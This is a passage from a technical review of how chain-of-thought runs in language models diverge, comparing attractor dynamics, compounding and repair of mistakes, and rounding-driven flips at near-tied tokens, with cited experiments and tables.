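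At temperature 1, the strongest push to the model's hidden state along this direction raised the share of repeated four-word sequences by about 0.26 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.43). The team also tried pushes in four other directions. Across all combinations of direction, strength and temperature, the change in repetition correlated at 0.84 with the later shift along the original direction, but only at 0.20 with the immediate shift. The effect seems to depend on what happens after the changed text feeds back into the model.

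For the position x along this direction, Johnson and colleagues propose the rule

x_{n+1} ≈ a + b x_n − c x_n³ + κ x_{n−1} + noise

With a and κ at zero, b at 1.5, c at 0.5 and no noise, this is the rule with two basins, but the data don't require the cubic term. Among the maps that used only the current position, straight lines, polynomials and more flexible curves predicted the next position about equally well. A straight-line rule normally has only one resting point, so these tests give no evidence of two basins. The steering results hold either way, but they show only that intervening inside the model can influence repetition, not that repetition has a basin.

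### Cycles in repeated paraphrasing

Clearer cycles appear when a model repeatedly rewrites a whole text. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, asked eight models, including GPT-4o and several sizes of Qwen2.5, to paraphrase a sentence and then keep paraphrasing their own output, for 15 rounds in all. The models soon alternated between two wordings. For example, in a sentence about the filibuster, "serves as a safeguard" became "acts as a protection" and then changed back.

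The team measured this by comparing each text with the one two rounds earlier:

periodicity = 1 − average edit distance between text i and text i−2

Edit distance runs from 0 for identical texts to 1 for texts that share almost nothing. A perfect two-step cycle would score 1, and scores for English sentences included 0.60 for Llama-3-70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. The attractor is fairly robust to large disturbances. The cycle persisted when the temperature was raised, when prompts were chosen at random from a set of four, and when four different models took turns. Replacing 5% of the words with synonyms after each round lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping the same share of words around lowered it to 0.62.

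Repeated paraphrasing encourages a cycle of length two. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B, and a model that sees only B can easily produce A again. Polishing and back-and-forth translation gave similar cycles. When Wang and colleagues also showed the model the previous version and required a text different from both that and the current one, the cycle grew to three steps. Their procedure also strengthened the cycle by sampling ten candidates each round and keeping the most probable one. The cycle was weaker when they kept a random candidate instead.

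A chain of thought lacks most of these features. Each round of paraphrasing discards everything except the latest text, whereas a reasoning model can attend to its whole argument so far. The model also has no instruction to preserve the meaning of its last paragraph. In reasoning, the closest counterpart to repeated paraphrasing is repeated self-correction, where a model reads its own answer and writes a new one.

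### Whether more reasoning steps shrink a disturbance

A mathematical version of the attractor view deals with chains of thought directly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, treat each reasoning step as a function of the state left by the previous step and of the prompt. They assume that a step passes on at most γ times any difference in the state and adds at most C times any difference in the prompt. If a disturbance changes the prompt by δ, the difference after K steps is then limited by

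difference after K steps ≤ (A γ^K + C (1 − γ^K)/(1 − γ)) × size of δ

where A is the largest factor by which the first step magnifies a change in the prompt. If γ is below 1, the limit approaches C/(1 − γ) times the size of δ as K grows. The structure is the same as in Horváth's inequality, with the disturbed prompt in place of the noise. Every step reads the prompt again, so the disturbance never fully disappears.

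The paper concludes that more reasoning steps reduce the effect of a disturbance but that no number of steps removes it. The formula supports only the claim that the effect may persist. Both runs start from the same empty state, so the first step can differ only through the prompt, and A cannot be larger than C. The upper limit on the effect therefore rises with the number of steps, K. With γ at 0.5 and both A and C at 1, the limit is 1.5 after one step, 1.75 after two and 1.88 after three, approaching 2. A rising limit does not mean that the actual effect rises, but the claim that more steps reduce the effect has to rest on the experiments.

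For those, the team used greedy decoding and gave four models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 11 to 29 differently worded prompts per question. They measured how much the answers varied by dividing the entropy of the answers by its largest possible value. With 20 prompts, unanimous answers score 0 and an even split between two answers scores 0.23. Scores fell as the number of reasoning steps rose, except that one-step answers, which were mostly to easy questions, also scored low. When the prompts demanded an exact number of steps, from 1 to 16, scores fell and then levelled off.

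This result is compatible with the seemingly opposite finding that errors become less consistent with length, because the entropy covers all answers, while error-incoherence can be high even when a model's answers nearly always agree. The chains also differ greatly in length, with 16 short steps in one case and thousands of tokens of reasoning in the other. The main curves pool all four models, and Qwen3-8B and the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 write longer chains and give more consistent answers. That could produce part of the fall in entropy even if extra steps had no effect.

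The team also estimated γ from the data and found values below 1 in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. But the values ranged from 0.01 to 0.90, and the estimates assume that the upper limit holds as an exact equation. They are consistent with contraction but provide little independent evidence for it.

### Loops in long chains of thought

Most of the evidence so far comes from small models, short texts or tasks unlike reasoning. Literal loops are an exception, since they have been observed in reasoning models. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran open reasoning models on problems from AIME, a US mathematics contest for school students. They counted a response as looping if any string of 30 consecutive words or tokens appeared at least 20 times. Under greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1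 looped in 76% of its responses, and the 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. Looping became less common as the temperature rose.

Most models looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B, which was trained on outputs from the larger QwQ-32B, looped on 51% of its responses to the hardest problems and 13% to the easiest. Overall, it looped on about 30% of responses, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B. If it had learned to copy QwQ-32B perfectly, it would loop no more often than QwQ-32B does, so Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to imperfect learning.

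They reproduced this in small transformers trained to find a path through a graph. In the training examples, the walker takes the correct step 70% of the time and returns to the start 30% of the time. At a junction with five exits, a model that cannot identify the correct exit spreads the 70% evenly, giving each exit 14%. Returning to the start, at 30%, is then the most likely step, so greedy decoding chooses it repeatedly. Greedy accuracy was 5%, whereas picking an exit at random would have given 20%.

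Loops also appeared when nothing was hard to learn. In another version of the task, all five exits from the junction were equally good guesses, but the trained model slightly preferred some of them and kept the same preferences each time it returned. Under greedy decoding, this very small bias was enough to create an attractor, and the model kept revisiting the same dead ends and solved 44% of the tasks. With sampling, a little noise was enough for it to escape, and it solved about 99%.

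In real reasoning models, Pipis and colleagues found that the probability of continuing a loop looks ordinary at first and climbs with each repetition, so escape gets harder with time. They produced the same effect in the graph task by making one training example in a thousand a pure loop. (They later found an error in how they had trained the small models and retrained them, which changed some details but not the main conclusions.) The basin of a loop therefore deepens as the run stays in it, because the repeated text becomes part of the state.

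In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) compared the hidden states of the same token in successive repetitions of such loops. The cosine similarity rose to nearly 1, and the straight-line distance between the vectors fell almost to zero. This is the most direct evidence of contraction in a reasoning model. Anisotropy alone is unlikely to explain it, because they compared identical tokens before and during the loop.

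The collapse begins before the words repeat. Duan and colleagues sorted sentences into 200 groups by their hidden states and found that a run started cycling through the same few groups while its sentences were still worded differently. These phases were full of words like "But" and "Wait", as the model kept retrying something it could not solve. A detector based on the hidden states caught 64% to 76% of loops early, typically by more than a thousand tokens, but it also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal runs.

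How common loops are depends heavily on the model and the task:

| Model | Problems chosen to provoke loops | SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (not a reasoning model) | 25% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with thinking | 5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, with thinking | 5% | 0% |

Many of these were loops of digits in long calculations, which every type of model produced. Loops of whole statements were much more common in reasoning models. But the commercial models, all from 2025, hardly ever looped on ordinary exam questions. Literal loops can therefore explain little of the link between reasoning length and inconsistent errors in the commercial models that Hägele and colleagues tested on similar questions. Any attractors that matter there must be subtler than repeated text.

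### Whether answers behave like attractors

An attractor could also be an answer that a run keeps returning to in new words. In one example from *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026), a model repeatedly refined its own solution to an olympiad-level mathematics problem. One run began with the correct answer, 499,000, and kept producing it. Another got stuck among a group of wrong answers. These runs fit the picture of two basins well, but they cover only one problem.

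*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) reports something similar for factual errors, describing correct and false continuations that start from the same state and separate when the model samples its first token. Interfering with the hidden state at a single step turned a correct run into a false one 87.5% of the time, while false runs were harder to correct. The paper interprets this as a deep basin for the false answer and a shallow one for the correct answer. The experiments did not map these basins, which are a way of summarising the results of the interventions.

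Other work suggests that wrong reasoning often fails to settle. *Beyond Scalars* (2026) divided reasoning into phases of reflection, exploration and certainty. In correct runs, a step of certainty led to another 37% of the time, compared with 18% in incorrect runs. Incorrect runs returned from certainty to reflection about half the time, twice as often as correct ones. A run that keeps switching between certainty and reflection could be moving around a cycle, or equally could be wandering without any attractor.

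Runs also do not always stay with a correct answer once they have found it. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) tracked which answer was most likely at successive points in a chain of thought and found that some runs moved away from a correct leading answer, and that some of these later returned to it. If answers are attractors, their basins must often be shallow enough for ordinary sampling to push a run out.

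### When attractors would raise or lower error-incoherence

Attractors can keep error-incoherence at 0, if every run on a question falls into the same wrong answer, or raise it, if runs split between basins with different answers. Anything that merges basins for wrong answers lowers error-incoherence. Such merging would fit Althoubi's result that a model's wrong answers match more often when it reasons than when it doesn't.

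The rule with two basins also shows how attractors could produce the observed link between length and incoherence. Suppose that 1 stands for a wrong answer and −1 for the right one, and that each run gets a single random push of +0.02 or −0.02 before the rule takes over. A question that starts at 0.1 moves to 0.12 or 0.08. Both lead to the wrong answer and get within 0.1 of it in six or seven steps. A question that starts at 0.01 moves to 0.03 or −0.01, which lead to different answers and take 10 and 13 steps to get equally close. Error-incoherence is 0 for the question with short runs and 0.5 for the one with long runs.

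Starting near the border caused both the disagreement and the delay. If the random pushes continued throughout, the same could happen among runs on one question. Runs that moved away from the border early would finish quickly and agree, while runs that stayed near it would take longer and disagree. Hägele and colleagues found this pattern when they compared shorter and longer runs on the same questions. On hard problems, the border may also be far more intricate than a single point, as *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning* (2026) found in models that reason without writing words.

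In this form, the attractor view is more a mechanism for the ordinary-uncertainty view than a rival to it. A question near the border is one on which the model is undecided. The attractor view adds the prediction that runs disagree because of what happens while they are undecided, and that further reasoning changes little once they have settled. An experimenter could test this by restarting runs from late points with new random numbers and counting how often the answer stays the same. The earlier result that forcing a model to keep going makes its answers more varied suggests that runs do not stay long in at least some basins.

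## The view that mistakes build on one another

On the compounding view, each step in a chain of thought may introduce a mistake that later steps rely on, so the chance of a correct answer falls as the chain gets longer. This explanation assumes that mistakes persist, so the strength of the effect depends on how often the model corrects them. It does not require chaos or attractors.

### The compounding formula

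Suppose each of n steps goes wrong with the same probability e, whatever happened earlier, and nothing ever fixes a mistake. Then

chance of a run with no mistakes = (1 − e)^n

If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of containing a mistake, the chance of having made no mistakes is 37% after 1,000 steps and less than 0.01% after 10,000. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces the popular form of this argument to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who concluded in 2023 that models writing one token at a time are "doomed" on long outputs.

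The same formula can support an optimistic reading. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves it for the number of steps at which the success rate drops to one half. That number is 69 at a per-step error rate of 1% and 693 at 0.1%, so a small gain in per-step accuracy makes the feasible task about ten times longer.

Arbuzov and colleagues object that tokens are not equally risky. They cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend much on distant context. If mistakes on the other tokens did no harm, 1,000 tokens would contain about 90 risky choices, and with an error rate of 0.001 on each, the chance of making no harmful mistakes would be about 91%. They also suggest that the number of risky choices grows more slowly than the text. They did not fit this model to data, and they expect the error rate on the risky tokens to be higher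 than average, so the 91% is only an illustration. Still, their objection is a good reason to count steps of an argument instead of tokens.

### What repair changes

A model can also notice a mistake and fix it. If it repairs a standing mistake with probability r at each step, the share of runs in error changes as follows:

next share in error = (1 − r) × current share + e × (1 − current share)

The share settles at e/(e + r), which is 9% when e is 0.001 and r is 0.01. Starting from no mistakes, the share of runs in error is:

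| Steps | No repair | r = 0.001 | r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.1% | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 43% | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 50% | 9.1% |

Repair makes little difference over 100 steps but determines the outcome over 10,000. In the last column, 63% of runs still make at least one mistake in the first 1,000 steps, but only 9% are in error at step 1,000. The number of mistakes in a chain of thought is therefore a weak predictor of whether the answer is right.

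This is a contraction, like x → 0.5x + 1. Each step multiplies the distance from the long-run share by 1 − e − r. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) uses the same model for repeated revisions of a whole solution. If each revision fixes a wrong solution 5% of the time and spoils a right one 1% of the time, the share of right solutions approaches 83%, even though most attempts to fix a wrong solution fail.

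Nobody has a good general estimate of r for chains of thought. One obstacle is that the people who labelled PRM800K, a standard collection of step-by-step solutions, stopped at the first mistake. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model to estimate the probability that each step breaks a valid argument and the probability that it repairs a broken one. When they used these estimates to guide another model's search for solutions, that model solved 72.2% of mathematics problems on average, compared with 68.9% when the repair probability was fixed at zero. So allowing for repair helps in judging an argument, though the experiment doesn't measure how often repairs happen.

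*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examines what models do after a detected failure. On several tasks that reward step-by-step work, thinking models recovered two to three times as often as ordinary ones, but they still recovered only 23% of the time on a set of visual puzzles. On LogiQA2, a logic test, the ordinary models recovered more often.

The chance of repairing a mistake also depends on its kind. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) gives separate recovery rates to syntax errors, which stop a program, and semantic errors, which let it run but return a wrong result. A mistake in a chain of thought doesn't halt it the way a syntax error halts a program, so most such mistakes are presumably of the second kind.

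AI agents do not always correct a mistake when there is evidence of it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a Claude model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. Because the sample included only failed runs, these figures understate how often agents recover in general.

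A repair must also come before the mistake becomes permanent, as Wang and colleagues illustrate with a simple model. At each step, a run without a mistake has a 3% chance of making one, and an uncorrected mistake has a 5% chance of becoming permanent. Raising the chance of repair per step from 0 to 25% raises the share of runs that avoid permanent failure for 100 steps from about 0.1 to about 0.6. In a chain of thought, mistakes become permanent when the model commits to its answer.

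### Whether one mistake makes the next more likely

The formula also assumes that mistakes are independent. An early mistake can affect later steps in two ways that are easy to confuse. A later step may be correct but start from a wrong number, so the original mistake persists. Or the early mistake may make the model reason worse, so that it makes new ones. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of data-analysis agents, found that the most common type of failure on long tasks was carrying wrong intermediate results into later work. This mostly describes persistence, which the formula already covers because it assumes that mistakes are never repaired.

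New mistakes follow old ones more often than chance would suggest. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. But a mixture of easy and hard problems could produce this gap by itself. If nine problems in ten had an error rate of 2% at every step and the tenth had 20%, an error would follow a correct step 3.5% of the time and another error 11% of the time, even though no error caused another. Wang and colleagues point to better evidence from repeated runs of a tool-use benchmark. With the model and task held constant, a tool call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from the usual sequence if the previous call had done so.

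Success rates on tasks of increasing length can't settle whether mistakes build on one another. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord showed that agents' results fitted a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. Later analyses found that the risk seemed to fall as a task went on, and Ord withdrew the hypothesis. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that such data cannot distinguish a risk that changes during a task from differences between tasks.

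If mistakes do breed mistakes, the growth could be exponential. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) assumes that each step's error rate rises by c times the sum of all earlier error rates, which gives

error rate at step t ≈ q × (1 + c)^(t − 1)

where q is the rate at the first step. If q is 0.001 and c is 0.005, the error rate is about 15% by step 1,000. This resembles the growth of a small gap under a positive Lyapunov exponent, except that the growing quantity is a probability of being wrong, not a distance between runs. The paper offers the formula as a rough intuition and does not fit it to data.

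*How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (2026) makes a closer link to dynamics by analysing a simplified transformer with linear attention. Each step multiplies the current error by a fixed matrix and adds a term from the context. The matrix determines whether errors stay bounded, build up steadily or grow exponentially, and the outcome depends on how much reasoning the model saw in training relative to the length of its context.

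### Seeding a model's history with mistakes

The cleanest way to test whether mistakes cause more mistakes is to introduce some deliberately. Sinha and colleagues did this with a task that needs almost no knowledge or planning. The prompt contained a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and wrote only the new total. The researchers marked a turn correct if the total changed by the right amount, even if the previous total was wrong, so that they didn't count the same mistake twice.

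All but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. That implies an average error rate of at least 4.5% per turn, and accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

To test whether longer text explained the decline, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the earlier answers were all correct, the smaller models were still less accurate than at the start because of the length, while models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. But as the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell, even in the largest models. The researchers call this self-conditioning. Hard problems can't explain it, because the researchers chose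 where to put the mistakes.

Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the answer right instead of continuing the pattern in their context. Another possible reason they give is that the setup deleted the thinking from earlier turns, leaving only the totals, and the new thinking did not refer back to those.

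In a long chain of thought, a mistake made 3,000 tokens earlier stays in the chain. When Gemma 3 models reasoned in writing and their earlier reasoning stayed in the history, planted mistakes still made them less accurate. Gemma 3 did not have Qwen3's training in reasoning, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the cause. Still, the result means that thinking models' immunity to mistakes from earlier turns is weak evidence that they are immune to mistakes within a single turn. Experiments that insert errors into a single chain of thought test this more directly.

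Thinking models from 2025 can carry out many steps in one go. When Sinha and colleagues gave the models all the words at once, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120. By the compounding formula, GPT-5 left an uncorrected mistake about once in 10,000 steps, so it either made mistakes extremely rarely or corrected most of them.

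Asking a model to check its work does not reliably raise r. When the researchers told models to recheck the total at every turn, the Gemma 3 models improved at first but then ran out of room for text. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking, since checking adds steps that can also go wrong.

### Hard steps that a model cannot get past

The assumption of a constant error rate can also fail badly. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) used a puzzle called Checkers Jumping, in which n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a row in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. Pushkin and Abbé put the winning strategy in the prompt and asked for one move at a time, in separate calls that showed only the current board. The model never saw its past mistakes, so it could not condition on them. It also could not repair them, so this setup closely matches the compounding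 formula.

In another test, each move was chosen by a vote in which an answer had to lead by three votes. OpenAI's o4-mini then solved 76% of puzzles with 11 checkers per side. If every move had the same error rate, it should have solved about 72% with 12 per side and 69% with 13. It solved 16% with 12 and none with 13. Longer rows make each move harder, but that can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5.2 with voting solved 96% of puzzles with 16 per side and none with 15.

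The reason is that almost all the risk comes from a few moves. Most moves had an error rate near zero, but some had one above 50%. Voting can't help on those moves if the wrong answers agree. If 60% of a model's answers to a move are the same wrong board and the rest are right, voting until one answer leads by three selects the wrong board 77% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten raises that to 98%. In the Tower of Hanoi, another puzzle they tested, no move had an error rate above 8% for o4-mini with up to 12 disks, and voting worked well.

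Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck, but the models could often get past a hard move if they started predicting from a different point. Their method, LEAD, has the model predict eight moves at a time and combines predictions that started from different points. GPT-5.2 got the hardest move of one puzzle right only half the time when it started there, but every time when it started two or three moves earlier. With LEAD, o4-mini solved 76% of the puzzles with 13 per side. A correct history therefore seems to help a model, just as a wrong one harms it, and removing the history removes both effects.

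An error rate can also jump because the model loses track of something. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan asked 126 model variants to count repeated letters. The models counted accurately up to some length and then failed abruptly, often guessing round numbers such as 500 or 1,000. Gemma 3 27B made its first mistake at 27 letters, the same point at which a direction in its hidden states stopped tracking the count. An accumulation of small slips would have produced a gradual drift. The models were mostly reading a list rather than building on their own output, so the result applies only indirectly to reasoning. But a chain of thought that relies on an unwritten count could fail in the same way without any earlier mistake.

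### Mistakes and divergence are different things

The compounding view is about mistakes, while the growth view is about differences between runs, and mistakes and differences can each occur without the other. For example, two runs can multiply 17 by 24 by different routes, one adding 340 and 68 and the other adding 240 and 168. Their words and hidden states differ from the first line onward, but neither contains a mistake and both reach 408. A model under greedy decoding may also make the same mistake on every run without the runs diverging.

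A mistake can be identified in a single run by checking it against a standard of correctness, while divergence is identified by comparing two runs, whether or not either is correct. A positive Lyapunov exponent therefore doesn't show that a model's reasoning is unreliable, nor does a high error rate show that its trajectories separate. The tool-use result above is ambiguous because a call that departs from the usual sequence may be a mistake or a good alternative.

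Repairing mistakes is also distinct from contraction, in which nearby runs converge. Two runs can each fix a mistake and go on using different methods. A contracting system can also pull a correct run towards a wrong answer, as when a model reconsiders a correct solution and abandons it.

### When mistakes scatter the answers and when they repeat

Compounding produces variance when different runs make mistakes in different places. If a model adding 500 numbers misreads one at random, one run may end 7 too high and another 40 too low. Compounding produces bias when every run makes the same mistake and then reasons correctly from it, so the final answers are all wrong in the same way. On the hard moves in Checkers Jumping, GPT-5.2 typically added one extra blue checker to a long row of blue checkers. For two of these moves, nearly all of its 100 answers were one of two boards.

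Arbuzov and colleagues similarly distinguish gaps in knowledge, which cause the same mistake on every run, from slips in reasoning, which vary. They cite a gain of 17.9 percentage points from majority voting on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, which is possible only if wrong answers vary. But they have no way to tell in advance which kind of mistake a task will produce. Voting barely helped Gemma 3 12B in the running-total task, so many of its mistakes probably recurred across samples, even though errors in addition would seem to be random slips.

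Compounding random slips do not necessarily make errors less consistent as the chain gets longer. If wrong answers never match, error-incoherence is (1 + a)/2, where a is accuracy. As slips accumulate, a falls from 1 to 0, and error-incoherence falls from nearly 1 to 0.5. The slips can produce the trend that Hägele and colleagues found only if they come on top of mistakes that were already consistent.

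For example, suppose a model always gives the same wrong answer to one question in ten. On the others, it slips with probability 0.001 per step, never repairs a slip, and never reaches the same wrong answer twice:

| Steps | Chance of a slip | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| 700 | 50% | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
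| 3,000 | 95% | 1.01 | 0.90 | 0.47 |

Up to 700 steps, bias and variance both rise and variance rises faster, as on GPQA. After that, nearly every run is wrong and error-incoherence falls again. With repair at r = 0.01, error-incoherence would instead level off at about 0.43. Compounding can reproduce the published trend, but so can the ordinary-uncertainty view. The shape of the curve at very long lengths would distinguish the two views better than its initial rise.

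Althoubi found that wrong answers match more often with reasoning switched on, which makes it harder to treat random slips as the main cause. Either the models correct many of their random slips, or the mistakes that remain at the end are mostly ones the model tends to repeat.

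## Whether runs part gradually or at one near-tied word

Two runs that end differently often begin with the same words, and explanations differ on what happens before the first mismatch. If small disturbances grow, the hidden states should drift apart while the words still match, and the next word should become more likely to differ as the run goes on. Alternatively, the difference between the hidden states could stay small and roughly constant, and the runs would part at a word where the model's top two choices were almost tied.

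Rounding errors provide a good test because they should be the only thing that makes two runs differ under greedy decoding from the same prompt. Experimenters can also make the errors larger or smaller by changing how many digits the hardware keeps.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers round numbers to a fixed number of binary digits. Language models usually run in one of two 16-bit formats, BF16 or FP16. After the leading 1, BF16 keeps 7 binary digits, FP16 keeps 10, and the 32-bit format FP32 keeps 23. The next number each format can store above 1 is about 1.0078 in BF16, 1.00098 in FP16 and 1.0000001 in FP32.

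Computer addition is not associative: the computer rounds after each step, so the order of addition can change the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. But 1 plus 0.0016 rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that rounds down to 1 again. In FP32, both orders give the same answer.

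A token's score is a sum of thousands of products. A graphics processor (GPU) splits this sum among many small units that work at the same time, then combines their partial sums. The split depends on the type and number of GPUs and on how many prompts they process together. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different scores on a busy server and a quiet one, though repeating the calculation on an unchanged setup normally gives identical text.

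### Twelve hardware configurations

To see how much this matters, Yuan's team ran two reasoning models and two ordinary ones with greedy decoding in 12 configurations. These combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 prompts. The results on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 were:

| Model | Spread in accuracy: BF16 | FP16 | FP32 | Spread in length: BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
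| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.2 points | 5.7 | 0 | 9,190 tokens | 5,990 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.6 | 6.0 | 0 | 9,349 | 7,822 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 211 | 48 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0 | 119 | 50 | 0 |

The spreads are standard deviations across the 12 configurations. For length, the researchers calculated one for each problem and then took the average.

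The 9-point spread in accuracy comes partly from the small test, where one answer changes the score by 3.3 points. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1 point in BF16. The lengths aren't fully comparable, because the reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048. Loops may explain some of the spread in length, since a stuck run continues until it reaches the limit.

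Yuan and colleagues report the probabilities of the top two words at the point where two answers diverged. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The gap between the two words' scores (logits) was therefore about 0.125 in the first run and almost zero in the second. BF16 stores scores between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125, so the two runs may have differed by a single rounding step.

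Before the runs parted, the probability of the top token varied between configurations with a standard deviation of typically 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points in BF16 and less than 0.1 in FP16. On MATH-500, this variation was about as large for the ordinary models as for the reasoning models, so larger rounding errors can't explain why the reasoning models were less stable. The reasoning models wrote much more, and their top two tokens were often very close in probability.

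### The noise is no larger where runs part

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, examined the exact step at which runs diverge. They ran the same models in BF16 and FP16 on the same GPU, with greedy decoding and at most 256 tokens in the main experiments. Across six models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, 49% to 100% of outputs differed between the formats. The 100% rate came from a reasoning model based on Qwen whose calculations sometimes break down completely in FP16. Four of the six models had rates between 59% and 82%.

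A simple inequality gives the condition for the second choice to overtake the first:

change in the second token's score − change in the first token's score > top-two margin

In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the change of format typically shifted each score by about 0.026, which makes the left side about 0.04 in size. A margin of 3 is therefore safe, but a margin of 0.01 is not. In principle, a flip could come from an unusually large disturbance or an unusually small margin. To find out which, the team compared the 59 mathematics prompts on which TinyLlama's two runs parted with the 41 on which they agreed:

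| Average at the measured step | Runs that part | Runs that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between hidden states | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Effect of that difference on the gap between the top two tokens | 0.025 | 0.026 |
| Top-two margin | 0.015 | 3.93 |

In 30 of the 59 cases, the top two scores were exactly equal in BF16. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters showed the same pattern, with average margins of 0.035 and 6.05.

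The small margins are unsurprising, because a small disturbance can't reverse a large margin. The distance between hidden states is more informative. It was no larger where the runs parted than where they agreed, but it should have been larger if a disturbance had grown until it forced a different word.

However, the experiment may have missed some of the build-up. In an earlier version of the comparison, only 58% of the diverging prompts flipped at the measured step. Exactly the same share flips when each format reprocesses the whole text, so that version seems to leave out any differences accumulated in the key-value cache. In 25 of the 59 cases, the two formats chose the same token after reprocessing the text and different tokens only when each used the cache from its own run. Giving the BF16 model the FP16 cache changed its choice to the FP16 one 47% of the time, and the reverse swap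 worked 36% of the time.

Stored differences therefore help to cause many flips, but they could do so without growing, and some flips happen without them. In *Tree Speculative Decoding with In-Call KV Repair on a Commercial Static-Graph NPU*, Woo and Kim (2026) traced one lost answer on a specialised AI chip. Two versions of the program, which processed either 16 or 32 tokens per call, produced the same 269 tokens and then chose different ones at a margin of 0.0625. When Woo and Kim fed those 269 tokens afresh through the 32-token version, it reproduced the same hidden state to the last bit and chose the same token as before, so this flip didn't require anything to build up over the run.

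Du and colleagues also tested how early the next token was settled by applying the final scoring step to the hidden states of earlier layers. By layer 20 of 22, the leading token was already the final choice in 90% of the agreeing cases but only 39% of the diverging ones. Runs therefore tend to part where the choice of token is still unsettled near the end of the calculation. This fits the ordinary-uncertainty view for single words, though uncertainty between "know" and "have" need not mean uncertainty about the answer.

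### Five predictions

If near-ties cause the flips, only some repairs should work. Du and colleagues tested five predictions. In the main repair, they recalculated the final scores in 32-bit arithmetic only at the roughly 1% of steps where the margin was below 0.001. Without repair, TinyLlama gave identical outputs on 41% of the mathematics prompts.

| Change | Prediction | Identical outputs |
|---|---|---|
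| Round scores to multiples of 0.001 | No effect | 41% |
| Multiply every score by the same number | No effect | 41% |
| Recalculate the top few scores in 32 bits | Helps, and two scores are enough | 63% |
| Recalculate every score in 32 bits | Helps equally | 63% |
| Extend the recalculation to earlier parts of the model | Helps less | 44% |

All five predictions held, but some were better tests than others. Multiplying every score by the same positive number can't change their order, so that prediction would have held whatever caused the flips. The result for the top two scores is more informative because it shows that the repairable flips are between two tokens.

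The last result is harder to interpret. Running the whole model in 32 bits raised agreement to 88%, so extra precision helps if the model uses it from the start. The researchers suggest that switching to the extra precision partway sends the run along a third path, which creates new flips. The repair fixed only 22 of the 59 diverging prompts. In 29 of the 59, the margin was above the threshold, so the repair never started. On an A100 GPU, the gain was 12 points instead of 22.

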